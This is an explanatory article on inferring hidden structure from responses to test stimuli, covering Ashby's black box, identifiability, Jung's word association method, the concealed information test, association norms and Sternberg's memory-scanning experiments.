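# Inferring hidden associations and internal structure from responses to test stimuli

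## What it means to study a system only through its responses

Psychologists, engineers and neuroscientists often have to work out how something operates when they cannot open it, or when opening it would ruin it. They can still choose inputs, record the outputs, and ask which internal arrangements could have produced them. A doctor who taps a patient below the knee and watches for the kick is reasoning this way about nerves in the lower back. A *black box* is a system that an investigator studies only through its inputs and outputs. Many kinds of system can be studied as black boxes, including a person's memory, a nerve cell, an electronic device, and a neural network that a company lets outsiders query but not inspect.

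The idea of studying a system only through its responses began with electrical engineers. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, described an engineer who is given a sealed box with terminals and must deduce what he can about its contents by applying voltages to some terminals and taking readings from others. The problem was sometimes a practical one, as when a secret bomb-sight had gone wrong and someone had to decide, without unsealing it, whether to send it back for repair or scrap it. Ashby, an English psychiatrist, generalised the problem to include a clinician testing the speech of a patient with brain damage and a child learning how a door handle moves a latch. Petrick (2020), in *Building the Black Box*, describes how the cyberneticians, who studied control and communication in animals and machines, took over the concept from electronic engineers. An index to Ashby's journal,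 ashby.info's *Black box, problem of the*, dates his first entry on the subject to 1951, beside a note that he had met the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

### The vocabulary

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines an input as any outside event that modifies an object, and an output as any change that the object produces in its surroundings. These definitions are too broad to use in an experiment. For example, a staircase light might have one switch at the bottom, another at the top, and wiring hidden behind the plaster, with the lamp on when exactly one switch is up. Flicking a switch is an input, but so is a passing lorry that shakes a loose contact, and the lamp warms the air as well as lighting it. Ashby therefore had the experimenter decide beforehand, at least provisionally, which inputs to use and which outputs to watch.

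A *stimulus* is an input that the experimenter chooses. Here it is a position of the two switches, and in other settings it may be a word, an image, an electrical pulse or a query. A *response* is what the experimenter measures after the stimulus, and it can include content, timing or strength. The lamp coming on is a response, and so is the half-second it takes to come on, if someone times it.

The *input-output behaviour* of a system is the complete rule that gives the response to each possible sequence of stimuli. The rule has to cover sequences because a response can depend on what happened before. In many apartment buildings, for example, the staircase light goes out by itself after a few minutes, so the lamp can be lit or dark with the switches in the same positions, and a list giving one response for each set of switch positions would be wrong.

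A system's *internal structure* consists of the states, parts, connections or stored associations that produce its behaviour. The *mechanism* is the way those parts produce the response, step by step. One staircase may have copper wires running between its switches, while another has switches that send radio signals to a chip in the ceiling. If both lamps follow the same rule, the two staircases illustrate a *many-to-one mapping*, in which different internal structures produce the same behaviour.

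A restaurant bill shows how an investigator can deal with this ambiguity. Two friends order a soup and a sandwich, and the bill lists only the total, 11 dollars. Many pairs of prices would give that total. Suppose the friends remember that soups cost 4 or 5 dollars and sandwiches 6 or 8. The four possible pairs add up to 10, 12, 11 and 13, so the soup must have cost 5 and the sandwich 6. These four pairs are the *candidate class*, the set of possible systems that the investigator is willing to consider before the experiment. The prices are *identifiable*, meaning that the responses determine them uniquely, given the candidate class and the allowed stimuli. If sandwiches cost 6 or 7 instead, two pairs would add up to 11, and the friends would need a new stimulus, such as ordering the soup alone, to tell them apart.

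Let B(M) be the input-output behaviour of a system M under the allowed stimuli. The systems in a candidate class are identifiable if B(M₁) = B(M₂) only when M₁ and M₂ are the same system. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely under stated assumptions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies it to explanations of neural networks, where it means that only one explanation satisfies a fixed standard of validity.

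An investigator with no candidate class is at a disadvantage in choosing tests. Ashby pointed out that someone who knows nothing about a box has no reason to prefer one test to another, and may as well choose the inputs by throwing dice. Investigators need experience with boxes of the same kind to judge which experiments are better.

### Three aims

People who probe a black box may want to predict its next response, find its input-output rule, or find its mechanism. They can easily mistake success at one goal for success at another.

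Prediction is the least demanding goal. A ground-floor tenant who only uses the bottom switch finds that up means on and down means off, and she can predict the lamp correctly for months as long as the top switch stays down. If a neighbour leaves the top switch up, the pattern reverses, although the wiring has not changed. She had learned only how the lamp responds to the stimuli she happened to use.

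Finding the rule means covering the other stimuli too. Ashby worked through a small case, a box with two possible inputs, α and β, and four possible outputs, f, g, h and j. The experimenter writes down the input and output at 17 successive moments, a record that Ashby called a protocol. He then sorts the record by asking, for each combination of input and present output, which output came next:

| Input | Next output after f | after g | after h | after j |
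|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | never observed | h | f |

Whenever a combination of input and output recurred, the same next output followed. The 17 readings therefore reduce to a rule with seven entries, which the experimenter can use to predict sequences he has not tried. The eighth entry, for β with g, is missing because g appeared only at the first moment, while the input was α. None of the seven known entries leads back to g, so further experiments on this box cannot show what β would have done there. Ashby called such states inaccessible and gave the extreme example of an enemy mine that explodes under investigation. Learning creates a milder version of this problem in living things, since a person who has heard a test word cannot go back to not having heard it. As Ashby noted, the usual solution is to test a fresh individual of the same species and assume that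 the difference does not matter.

Ashby concluded from this example that once the experimenter has chosen the inputs and outputs, he can learn about the box only what re-coding the protocol can give him, "all that, and nothing more".

Finding the mechanism goes beyond re-coding. Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguished the behaviouristic study of an object, which deliberately leaves out its structure and internal organisation, from what they called functional analysis, whose main goal is to study that organisation. For a neural network, Méloux and colleagues divide the search for a mechanism into finding *what* procedure the network carries out and *where* among its parts this happens.

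Someone may know a rule completely and still not know the mechanism. Ashby's illustration is a pair of machines. In the first, an axle turns a heavy wheel through a spring, and the wheel dips into a trough of liquid that slows it. The axle's position is the input and the wheel's position is the output. The second is an electrical circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. Its input is a voltage, and its output is the total current that has passed. With suitably matched parts, both machines obey the equation

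a·z″ + b·z′ + c·z = w

where w is the input as it varies over time, z is the output, z′ is the speed at which z changes, and z″ is the rate at which that speed itself changes. In the first machine a stands for the wheel's inertia, b for the friction of the liquid and c for the stiffness of the spring. In the second, a is the inductance of the coil, b the resistance, and c is 1 divided by the capacitance. Start both from rest, cover everything except the dials, and no series of inputs, however long, will separate them. An experimenter who has worked out the equation can predict every reading on the dials and has no way to tell whether the cover hides a wheel or a coil.

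In principle, someone who knows a system's mechanism can work out its rule, and someone who knows the rule can predict every response. Inferring the rule from responses, or the mechanism from the rule, requires assumptions, and most of the difficulty in black-box work is in stating them.

### Two circuits with one behaviour

The staircase rule, "on when exactly one of the two inputs is on", is small enough to show all of this in full. Logic circuits can compute it from three kinds of part. An AND gate gives "on" when both of its inputs are on, an OR gate gives "on" when at least one of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. Call the inputs x and y, and consider two designs:

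- Circuit A computes (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y): at least one input is on, and not both.
- Circuit B computes (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x): x is on without y, or y is on without x.

Each circuit has two inner gates whose results feed the final stage. With 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", these are the values that the wires carry:

| x | y | A: x OR y | A: x AND y | A: output | B: x AND NOT y | B: y AND NOT x | B: output |
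|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output columns agree in every row. Two on-off inputs allow only four stimuli, so once an experimenter has tried all four, repeating them will not help. The experiment has achieved the first two aims but cannot achieve the third.

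A probe on an inner wire can distinguish the two circuits. With both inputs on, both inner gates give 1 in circuit A and 0 in circuit B, so measuring either gate identifies the circuit. The choice of stimulus still matters. When x alone is on, the inner gates read 1 and 0 in the same order in both circuits, and probing them reveals no difference. Outside knowledge, such as a parts list, could also settle the question without a probe, since circuit A contains one NOT gate and circuit B contains two.

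The conclusion drawn from the probe holds only because the investigator had already narrowed the field to two designs. Méloux and colleagues enumerated the formulas that compute this function from AND, OR and negation, nested no more than three levels deep, and found 56. One of them, (x OR y) AND ((NOT x) OR (NOT y)), differs only slightly from circuit A. Both have the same OR gate, so the investigator cannot distinguish them by probing that gate and has to probe the other inner gate as well. Without a limit on depth, the number of designs is unlimited. Ashby credits the engineer and mathematician Claude Shannon with the proof that indefinitely many networks of relays, which are electrically operated switches, can produce any given behaviour. The same problem arises in small trained neural networks, with far more candidates.

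The claim that four tests establish the rule assumes that the circuit has no memory, so its output depends only on the present inputs. There are 16 possible rules for such a circuit, since each of the four stimuli can give 0 or 1, and four answers pick out one of the 16. A circuit with a hidden counter could match A for its first thousand trials and then give 0 forever, and an experimenter who stopped at a thousand would not know. A theorem establishes a general limit of this kind for a standard type of machine, one that moves among a finite number of internal states as it reads its inputs. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with*, no algorithm can identify every such machine when the experimenter does not know how many states it has. Many individual machines can still be identified, and the mathematician Edward Moore worked out in 1956 what experiments on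 such machines can establish.

The next nine cases come from psychology, systems theory, neuroscience and artificial neural networks. In each, we can state fairly exactly what the experimenter put in, what came out, and what assumption was used to infer the system's internal structure from its responses. The cases differ in how far anyone can check the inference, from human memory, where no instrument can read a stored association directly, to artificial networks, where every internal number can be inspected after the experiment.

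## Word association tests, from Galton to guilty-knowledge tests

In *Psychometric Experiments* (1879), the English scientist Francis Galton reported an experiment on himself. He wanted to know which ideas came to him when he saw a word, and how often the same ones came back. He explained that this is hard to find out because the first ideas are so faint that watching for them disturbs them. So he let his mind run freely for a few seconds, until about two ideas had come, then stopped and wrote them down before they faded.

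Galton began by walking along Pall Mall, a London street, and letting each object he passed suggest a thought or two. The variety of the ideas amazed him. When he repeated the walk some days later, he noticed that many of the same ideas came back, and he compared them to extras in a stage procession who march off one side and come round the back to march on again. To count the repeats, he needed stimuli that he could present again in the same form.

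Galton wrote words on slips of paper and tucked each slip partly under a book, where he could read it only by leaning forward. He started a stopwatch when he saw the word, stopped it when about two ideas had arisen directly from the word, and wrote down the ideas and the time. He went through his final list of 75 words four times, about a month apart, in England and abroad.

The four rounds took 660 seconds of thinking and gave him 505 ideas, but only 289 different ones:

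| Rounds in which the idea came up | Different ideas | Entries in his record |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 29 | 116 (23%) |
| Three | 36 | 108 (21%) |
| Two | 57 | 114 (23%) |
| One | 167 | 167 (33%) |

Two-thirds of the entries belonged to ideas that came up more than once. Galton had expected some repetition, but much less than this. He concluded that a person has a small working stock of ideas and goes over them constantly without remembering having done so. Remembering his earlier answers would also have produced repeats. Galton was sure he had not remembered them, but nobody else could check.

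A repeated idea does not show what kind of link produced it. The word "abasement" made Galton think of the foundations of a half-built house in all four rounds, because he had either misread it as "a basement" or made a pun on it.

He then tried to work out when in his life each association had first formed, and managed it to his satisfaction for 124 of them:

| When the association formed | Number dated | Came up in all four rounds | Came up once |
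|---|---|---|---|
| Boyhood and youth | 48 | 12 | 16 |
| Later manhood | 57 | 10 | 33 |
| Quite recently | 19 | 0 | 14 |

A quarter of the early associations came up every time, and none of the recent ones did. Galton took this as a measure of how firmly early education fixes a person's associations, and he noticed that his own were full of ideas common among English people of his class. Selection could also explain the figures, because a boyhood association that a man in his fifties still has must have lasted forty years already, whereas he will soon lose many of his recent ones. The early associations would therefore look more durable even if those formed at every age were equally fragile at first. Galton could also date 22 of the 29 ideas that came up four times but only 63 of the 167 that came up once, so persistent ideas are over-represented in the table.

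He did not print the ideas themselves. Such records, he wrote, "lay bare the foundations of a man's thoughts with curious distinctness".

### Jung's test

Early in the twentieth century, Carl Jung and other psychiatrists in Zurich began using word association to find things that a person was hiding or did not know about himself. Jung described his procedure to an American audience in *The Association Method* (1910). He gave a single instruction, "Answer as quickly as possible the first word that occurs to your mind," and then read out one hundred words, one at a time. He timed each answer to a fifth of a second with a stopwatch. Then he went through the list again and asked the person to recall each answer.

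Jung chose the words to touch on what he called *complexes*. A complex is a group of ideas that a strong feeling holds together, such as everything a person connects with an unhappy marriage, and Jung thought that people were often unaware of their own. He believed that a word touching a complex would disturb the answer, and he looked for these signs:

- an unusually long reaction time, or no answer at all
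- an answer of several words, although the instruction asked for one
- repetition of the stimulus word before answering
- the same answer to many unrelated words
- a slip of the tongue, a switch into a foreign language, or an otherwise strange answer
- failure to remember the answer in the second round
- a slow or odd answer to the next word, as if the feeling had carried over

One short series shows how he used the first sign. Peterson and Jung (1907), in *Psycho-Physical Investigations with the Galvanometer and Pneumograph in Normal and Insane Individuals*, printed thirteen answers from one patient. Here they are from slowest to fastest, with each word's place in the series:

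| Seconds | Place | Stimulus | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5.0** | 3rd | **water** | deep |
| **4.0** | 10th | **lake** | water |
| **3.8** | 13th | **swim** | can swim |
| **3.4** | 6th | **ship** | sink |
| 1.8 | 11th | sick | well |
| 1.6 | 8th | wool | knit |
| 1.6 | 4th | stick | knife |
| 1.6 | 2nd | green | meadow |
| 1.6 | 7th | ask | answer |
| 1.4 | 9th | spiteful | friendly |
| 1.4 | 1st | head | hair |
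| 1.2 | 12th | ink | black |
| 1.2 | 5th | long | table |

Nine answers took between 1.2 and 1.8 seconds. The other four, all to stimuli related to water, took between 3.4 and 5 seconds. When Peterson and Jung questioned the patient, he said he had recently been very depressed and had decided to drown himself.

The pattern is unlikely to be an accident. There are 715 ways to choose four words out of thirteen, so the four slowest answers would fall on exactly these words by chance about once in 715 tries. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the investigators noticed the theme after seeing the times and picked this series to illustrate the method. Even so, something about water probably slowed this man down.

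The reaction times could not show what had caused them. A sailor who had lost a ship, a man who had nearly drowned as a child and someone frightened of a coming swimming test might all have produced the same times. In the previous section's terms, this is a many-to-one mapping, and Peterson and Jung resolved the ambiguity by asking the patient.

In February 1908 Jung had a chance to try the test on a theft whose culprit was later identified. A nurse at his hospital had lost 70 francs from a cupboard, and three colleagues were the most likely suspects. Jung chose critical words from the details of the theft, such as "key", "fur", "leather" and "Dosenbach", the name of a shoe shop whose receipt was in the stolen pocketbook. He added words such as "theft" and "police", then mixed them all with twice as many neutral words.

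During the test, Jung thought the head nurse was guilty. She was agitated, her pulse was 120, and she looked suspicious to him. But the reaction times implicated her friend, who took on average 1.2 seconds longer over critical words than over neutral ones, compared with 0.4 seconds for the head nurse and 0.6 for the third woman. The friend also forgot slightly more of her answers in the second round, 34 percent compared with 28 and 30 percent for the other two. The friend confessed that evening.

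A single success with three suspects is weak evidence, since a guess would have been right one time in three. But the head nurse had helped to look for the money and knew every detail of the theft, and the critical words disturbed her least, so something more than familiarity with the details slowed her friend.

### Other reasons for a slow answer

Galton had already noticed that some words take longer to respond to for reasons unrelated to feeling. He was slow to respond to "carriage" because there are so many kinds of carriage that none came to mind first, while "landau", the name of one kind, brought an image at once. A rare word, a word with several meanings or a moment's inattention could also delay a response. Peterson and Jung considered unusual words and lapses of attention, but argued that these could not explain how often long response times occurred or how long they were.

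In *Studies in Word-Association*, Jung (1919) reported that 48 of 200 stimulus words drew delayed answers from at least five of eleven people. He judged that about 83 percent of the delays came from the emotional value of the words and the other 17 percent from the words being difficult or rare.

Jung's threshold weakens the result. He counted an answer as delayed if it took longer than that person's own median time, so up to half of anybody's answers could qualify. One man, whose answers Jung analysed closely, exceeded his median on 31 percent of the words. If all eleven people had done the same, and their slow answers had fallen at random, about 47 of the 200 words would have drawn five or more slow answers, almost exactly the number Jung found. Chance would also have produced about five words that slowed seven or more people, but there were 14, so some words really are slow for most people.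 However, Jung himself decided which of them were emotional.

He also had an explanation for slow answers to words that did not look emotional. Nine of the eleven people were slow to answer "naturally", and he attributed this to the word "kiss", which came just before it. A feeling may well carry over from one word to the next, but an investigator who allows for that can trace almost any slow answer to a complex.

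Jung did run one direct check. In 1905 he had given a young man suspected of theft 37 critical words mixed with 63 neutral ones, accused him based on his answers and obtained a confession. He then gave the test to two other people, one who knew about the theft and one who did not. The International Association for Analytical Psychology's *Abstracts of the Collected Works of C.G. Jung* describes the outcome as disappointing because both showed signs of a complex at the critical words, though fewer than the suspect. Jung blamed the many meanings of each word, since a word connected with the crime may remind an innocent person of something unrelated to it.

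Two further checks were of limited use. Jung studied 28 people, nearly all of them patients, and found that answers they later failed to remember had carried about twice as many other signs as answers they remembered. The signs therefore tend to occur together, but they would also do so if difficult words caused them all. Peterson and Jung looked for outside confirmation with a galvanometer, which registered small changes in an electric current passing through the body. They took these changes as a measure of emotion. In one man's first series, slow answers went with smaller deflections than fast ones (4.5 millimetres against 6.1), but in his second series they went with larger ones (5.7 against 4.4). Peterson and Jung called the two results contradictory.

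Later researchers found a way to measure how much choice a word leaves open. If a share p₁ of people give one answer, p₂ give another, and so on, the *response entropy* of the word is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The entropy of the responses to a word, measured in bits, is 0 when everyone gives the same answer, 1 when people split evenly between two answers, and 3 when they split evenly among eight. Work with the Kent–Rosanoff list, a standard set of one hundred stimulus words, indicates that long reaction times, rare answers and forgotten answers all depend substantially on entropy. An examiner who wants to infer emotion from a slow answer therefore first has to know how long people generally take to respond to that word. Jung's method of looking for one answer that recurs across different words holds up better.

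### Lykken's change to the design

In 1959 the American psychologist David Lykken introduced the guilty-knowledge test, now usually called the *concealed information test*. The examiner asks a multiple-choice question about a detail that the culprit should recognise and an innocent person should not. Lykken tested students after a mock theft in which students had hidden the loot in a locker. For one question, the examiner asked where the thief had hidden it and read out five places, including the locker, while an instrument recorded the electrical conductance of the student's skin, which rises with sweating.

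The test relies on the *orienting response*, a well-studied reflex to anything new or personally significant, such as one's own name. The bodily changes include a rise in skin conductance, and they fade as similar stimuli repeat. The locker stands out from the other four places only to someone who knows about it.

Jung had to consider every complex a person might have, and his innocent suspects could react to "police" for reasons of their own. Lykken only had to consider whether a person recognised the detail. A nervous innocent person may react strongly to all five places, but has no reason to react most strongly to the correct one.

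The chance of a false accusation then follows from arithmetic. If a question has m equally plausible alternatives, an innocent person's largest response falls on the correct one with probability 1/m. Call that a hit. With n separate questions, the probability of exactly k hits is

C(n, k) × (1/m)ᵏ × (1 − 1/m)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of n. Suppose the examiner asks six questions with five alternatives each and treats four or more hits as a sign of knowledge. An innocent person gets four hits with probability 15 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8² = 0.0154, five with probability 0.0015 and six with probability 0.0001, which makes about 1.7 percent in all.

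No such formula gives the hit rate for a guilty person, which depends on what he noticed and remembers. If, for illustration, he gives his largest response to the correct alternative 70 percent of the time, the two kinds of error compare like this:

| Questions | Hits needed | Innocent person accused | Guilty person missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 2 | 10.4% | 22% |
| 6 | 4 | 1.7% | 26% |
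| 10 | 6 | 0.6% | 15% |

Asking more questions can let the examiner clear more of the innocent and still catch more of the guilty. The error rates also depend on the cutoff score. Lykken gave 2 points when the largest response fell on the correct alternative and 1 point when the second largest did, and he called a student guilty at 7 or more points out of 12. An innocent person given six questions with five alternatives each would score 7 or more about 7.7 percent of the time.

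Lykken had students enact a murder, a theft, both or neither, and then interrogated them. Of the 50 interrogations about a crime the student had enacted, 44 reached the cutoff. None of the other 48 did, although chance alone would have produced three or four.

### Accuracy and its limits

Many laboratories have since repeated the experiment. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad's *The validity of psychophysiological detection of information with the Guilty Knowledge Test* (2003) pooled 80 laboratory studies that measured skin responses. It expressed each result as an effect size d, the difference between the average scores of informed and uninformed people divided by the spread within each group. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large. The average was 1.55, and in studies that used a mock crime it was 2.09. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 2.09 means that a randomly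 chosen informed person outscores a randomly chosen uninformed one about 93 percent of the time. The ten studies closest to ideal conditions averaged 3.12.

Percentages are easier to understand but depend on the cutoff each study used. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad cite three reviews, the first of which covered ten experiments and found that examiners correctly classified 84 percent of the guilty and 94 percent of the innocent. The corresponding figures were 81 and 96 percent in the second review and 76 and 83 percent in the third. In all three, examiners misclassified a larger share of the guilty than of the innocent.

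Other researchers have measured a brain wave, the P300, instead of skin responses. The P300 is a positive voltage that appears on the scalp about 300 to 800 milliseconds after a person sees something significant. Knappe, Ullsperger and Kirschner, in *Decoding deception with the P300* (2025), combined 54 experiments or conditions and found an average effect of 1.59. The results varied widely, and they estimated that the effect in a new study might lie between 0.31, which would be nearly useless in practice, and 2.87.

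Much of this variation came from people who tried to beat the test. An examinee can secretly wiggle a toe or press a finger whenever an irrelevant item appears, which makes that item significant too. In one set of experiments that Knappe and colleagues included, examiners detected 47 percent of guilty people who did not try this, and between 11 and 27 percent of those who did. A newer procedure, the complex trial protocol, is harder to beat this way. In the older version, the examinee must pick out a target from the stream of items that contains the crime detail, and the target and the detail compete for attention. In the newer one, the examinee first presses a key to show that they have seen an item, and about a second later makes a separate decision about a second stimulus.

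Resistance is only one of the problems outside the laboratory. The calculated rate of false accusations assumes that the detail has not leaked, but newspapers and police interviews often leak details. It also assumes that the wrong alternatives are as plausible as the right one. The culprit must also have noticed the detail. Several of Lykken's mock murderers said afterwards that they had not seen the chess set on the bookcase, which was the answer to one of the questions. Finally, the test detects knowledge of the crime, which an innocent person may also have. Jung's innocent head nurse knew exactly what was in the stolen pocketbook, so a test of this kind might well have picked her out.

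Police seldom use the guilty-knowledge test outside Japan. When Ben-Shakhar and Elaad wrote, they found only two published studies of real investigations. The accuracy figures come almost entirely from volunteers with little at stake.

Newer versions of the test change the response measured or the stimulus shown. Examiners can measure reaction times, as Jung did, but they now compare a person's times for the critical item with their times for matched alternatives. *No evidence for the utility of negative cues*, a 2026 article on this form of the test, describes slower responses to recognised items as a key finding of earlier work. In *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024) told some of their 81 participants where an imaginary terrorist attack would take place, then moved a dot across a map. When the dot passed the target,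 the informed participants breathed less and their skin conductance rose. The others showed neither change. Because the dot can pass over every point on a map, a version of this test might help investigators search for a location they do not know.

### From answers to a network

Lykken avoided the question of how people in general respond to a word. Other psychologists studied it by collecting *free-association norms*, tables of the answers that large numbers of people give to the same words. The largest current project is Small World of Words, which runs online and uses the same design in about 20 languages. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026) presents its German data, which volunteers contributed between 2012 and 2025.

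Each participant saw 14 to 18 stimulus words, or cues, and typed the first three words that came to mind for each. After removing careless participants and correcting spelling, the team kept 5,877 cues with 55 participants each, for a total of 868,814 answers. Every analysis starts from a table with one row for each cue and one column for each of the 85,227 different answers. Each cell contains the number of times that answer followed that cue.

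Turning the table into a network takes one more step. Here is a miniature version with invented numbers:

| Cue | "cold" | "winter" | "snow" | "scarf" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | – | 30 | 12 | 5 |
| winter | 28 | – | 35 | 4 |
| snow | 20 | 41 | – | 0 |

Each cue becomes a point. An arrow runs from one cue to another if people gave the second as an answer to the first, and its strength is the number of times they did. The arrow from "cold" to "snow" has strength 12, but the arrow back has strength 20. "Scarf" was never a cue in this example, so it has no point, and answers of "scarf" are dropped. About a third of the answers in the German data are dropped this way. The rest form a network of 5,877 points and 242,330 arrows, or about 41 arrows leaving each word.

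Raw counts favour words that people say in response to almost any cue. "Geld" (money) was the most frequent answer in German, as "money" was in English. To correct for this, researchers can compare how often an answer follows a particular cue with how often it appears overall. If "money" makes up 1 percent of all answers but 20 percent of the answers to "bank", it is 20 times as common there as usual. The *positive pointwise mutual information* of the pair is the logarithm of that ratio, or zero if the ratio is below 1.

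The corrected associations predict other behaviour fairly well. Aeschbach and colleagues compressed the table of associations to 300 columns and used it to estimate how closely related pairs of words are. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.73 with six sets of human ratings, compared with 0.52 and 0.49 for two language models trained on text. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one. Researchers also use norms of this kind as a human baseline when they give word association tests to language models.

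The norms also show that it is normal to give a few answers that nobody else gives. In the German data, 49,002 answers occurred only once, or about one in every 18, though that count includes some leftover misspellings and second and third answers, which tend to be less obvious than first ones. This bears on Jung's signs of a complex, because Peterson and Jung held that a striking and unusual answer, given with sudden embarrassment, made it certain that the word had struck one.

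A network of this kind describes a population, and each person in the sample answered only a tiny fraction of the cues. If half the answers to "bank" are "money" and half are "river", every speaker might have both associations, equally strong, or half the speakers might think only of money and the other half only of rivers. The counts and the arrows in the network would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to give the same people the same cue more than once, as Galton did with his 75 words.

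## Reaction times and the search of short-term memory

Jung treated a slow answer as a sign of feeling. Other psychologists have used reaction times to work out which steps occur between a stimulus and a response, and whether a person takes them one after another or all at once.

The method began in 1850, when the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz stimulated a nerve at two distances from its muscle and compared how long the muscle took to twitch. The difference was the time the signal needed to cover the extra stretch of nerve. If the two points are 6 centimetres apart and the farther one takes 2 milliseconds longer, the signal travels at 30 metres per second, which is about the speed Helmholtz found. According to a draft textbook chapter, *Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing* (2004), many people had until then believed that thought was instantaneous.

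In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders applied the same subtraction to mental steps. He compared three kinds of task:

- In a simple task, a person presses a key whenever a light comes on.
- In a discrimination task, the light may be red or green, and the person presses only for red.
- In a choice task, the person presses one key for red and another for green.

Suppose these take 200, 240 and 290 milliseconds on average. By Donders's reasoning, telling the colours apart takes 240 − 200 = 40 milliseconds, and choosing a key takes 290 − 240 = 50.

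The subtraction is valid only if the extra step leaves the rest of the task unchanged. Someone who knows she may have to hold back might keep her finger less ready to move, and the 40 milliseconds would then include some of that hesitation. In *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, the psychologist James Townsend (1990) considered the method useful but described its assumptions as strong.

### Sternberg's experiment

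Saul Sternberg, a psychologist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, found a way to time a mental step without adding another step to the task. He changed only how much people had to remember.

In the first experiment of *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (Sternberg, 1966), eight students saw lists of one to six different digits, shown one at a time for 1.2 seconds each. A warning signal followed two seconds after the last digit, and then a test digit appeared. The student pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the list and another if it had not. At every list length, half the test digits had been in the list. A student who had just seen 3, 8, 1 and 6 would pull the "yes" lever for 8 and the "no" lever for 5.

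In this design, a digit on a short list was more likely to be the test than a digit on a long one. If the list was a single digit, that digit was the test on half of all trials, so the student could predict it fairly well. With six digits, each was the test on only one trial in twelve. Sternberg removed this difference in a second experiment, in which people kept the same list for 180 trials. He showed one digit on 4 of every 15 trials, two others on 2 each, and the remaining seven on 1 each. The list was either the first digit, the next two, or four of the rarer ones, so the correct answer was "yes" on 4 trials in 15 whatever the list's length.

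| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8 | 6 |
| Digits to remember | 1 to 6, new on each trial | 1, 2 or 4, same for 180 trials |
| Wrong lever | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Extra time per remembered digit | 37.9 ms | 38.3 ms |
| Intercept | 397.2 ms | 369.4 ms |

In both experiments, average reaction time rose with the number of remembered digits in almost a perfect straight line, which accounted for 99.4 percent of the variation in the averages. For the first experiment the line was

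reaction time = 397.2 + 37.9 × s milliseconds

where s is the number of digits. It gives 435 milliseconds for one digit and 625 for six.

Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, and that each comparison takes about 38 milliseconds. Psychologists call this a *serial* search. The intercept is the time for everything that does not depend on the length of the list, such as seeing the test digit and moving the lever. At that rate, a person checks about 26 digits a second, around four times as fast as people can silently say their names. Sternberg therefore thought this search was separate from the silent rehearsal his students reported.

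Sternberg also asked whether the search stops when it finds a match. If it did, a "yes" answer to a list of six would need 3.5 comparisons on average, since the match could be anywhere in the list, while a "no" would need all six. The line for "yes" would be half as steep as the line for "no". For lists of two to six digits, however, the two slopes differed by only 3.1 milliseconds, about as much as the margin of error. Sternberg concluded that the search is *exhaustive*, meaning that it continues to the end of the list even after finding the digit. An exhaustive search makes unnecessary comparisons, but he pointed out that it could still be efficient if checking for a match were slow compared with making the comparisons, because one check at the end would take less time than a check after each digit.

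### Searching everything at once

In a *parallel* search, all the comparisons start together, and an exhaustive parallel search ends when the slowest comparison finishes. If the comparison times vary, the search takes longer on average when there are more digits, but each extra digit adds less time than the one before. The highest number on a roll of dice behaves similarly. It averages 3.5 with one die, 4.47 with two and 4.96 with three.

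Sternberg knew this and tested for it. If the comparison times are independent and have standard deviation σ, the slowest of s comparisons exceeds the average single one by at most

σ × (s − 1) / √(2s − 1)

on average. For six digits the limit is 1.51σ. Sternberg's times rose by about 190 milliseconds between one digit and six, so the comparison times would need a standard deviation of at least 126 milliseconds. When he applied the limit to the "no" answers in both experiments, the observed times rose too steeply for a parallel search of this kind.

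His calculation assumed that each comparison runs as fast alongside others as it does alone. Townsend pointed out that the calculation therefore does not rule out a large class of parallel systems, in which comparisons slow each other down because they share a limited capacity.

Downloading two files over one internet connection is similar. If each file takes 10 seconds on its own, downloading both takes 20 seconds whether the computer downloads them one after the other or together, because files downloaded together each get half the speed. The total time therefore does not show which method the computer used. The first file does finish earlier in the serial case, after 10 seconds instead of 20, but with a particular kind of random variation, even that difference disappears.

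Suppose the time for one comparison, when it has all the person's capacity, follows an *exponential distribution* with rate v. The probability that the comparison takes longer than t is then e^(−vt), and the average time is 1/v. The distribution is memoryless, which means that however long a comparison has already lasted, the time it still needs has the same distribution as at the start.

Now take two remembered digits. In a serial search, the first comparison takes an exponential time with rate v, and so does the second. In a parallel search with the same total capacity, things go as follows:

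1. Both comparisons start together, each at rate v/2. The probability that both are still running at time t is e^(−vt/2) × e^(−vt/2) = e^(−vt). The wait until one of them finishes is therefore exponential with rate v.
2. The remaining comparison takes over the freed capacity and runs at rate v. Because exponential times have no memory, the time it has already spent makes no difference, and it needs a further exponential time with rate v.

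Both searches consist of two successive intervals with the same distribution, so their total times have the same average, 2/v, and the same spread. Each digit is equally likely to finish first in the parallel search, as in a serial search that takes the digits in random order. With s digits, each comparison in the parallel search starts at rate v/s, and by the same reasoning both searches have s intervals and an average total of s/v. Setting 1/v to 37.9 milliseconds reproduces Sternberg's straight line exactly. Repeating his experiment could not distinguish the two searches, however many times it was done.

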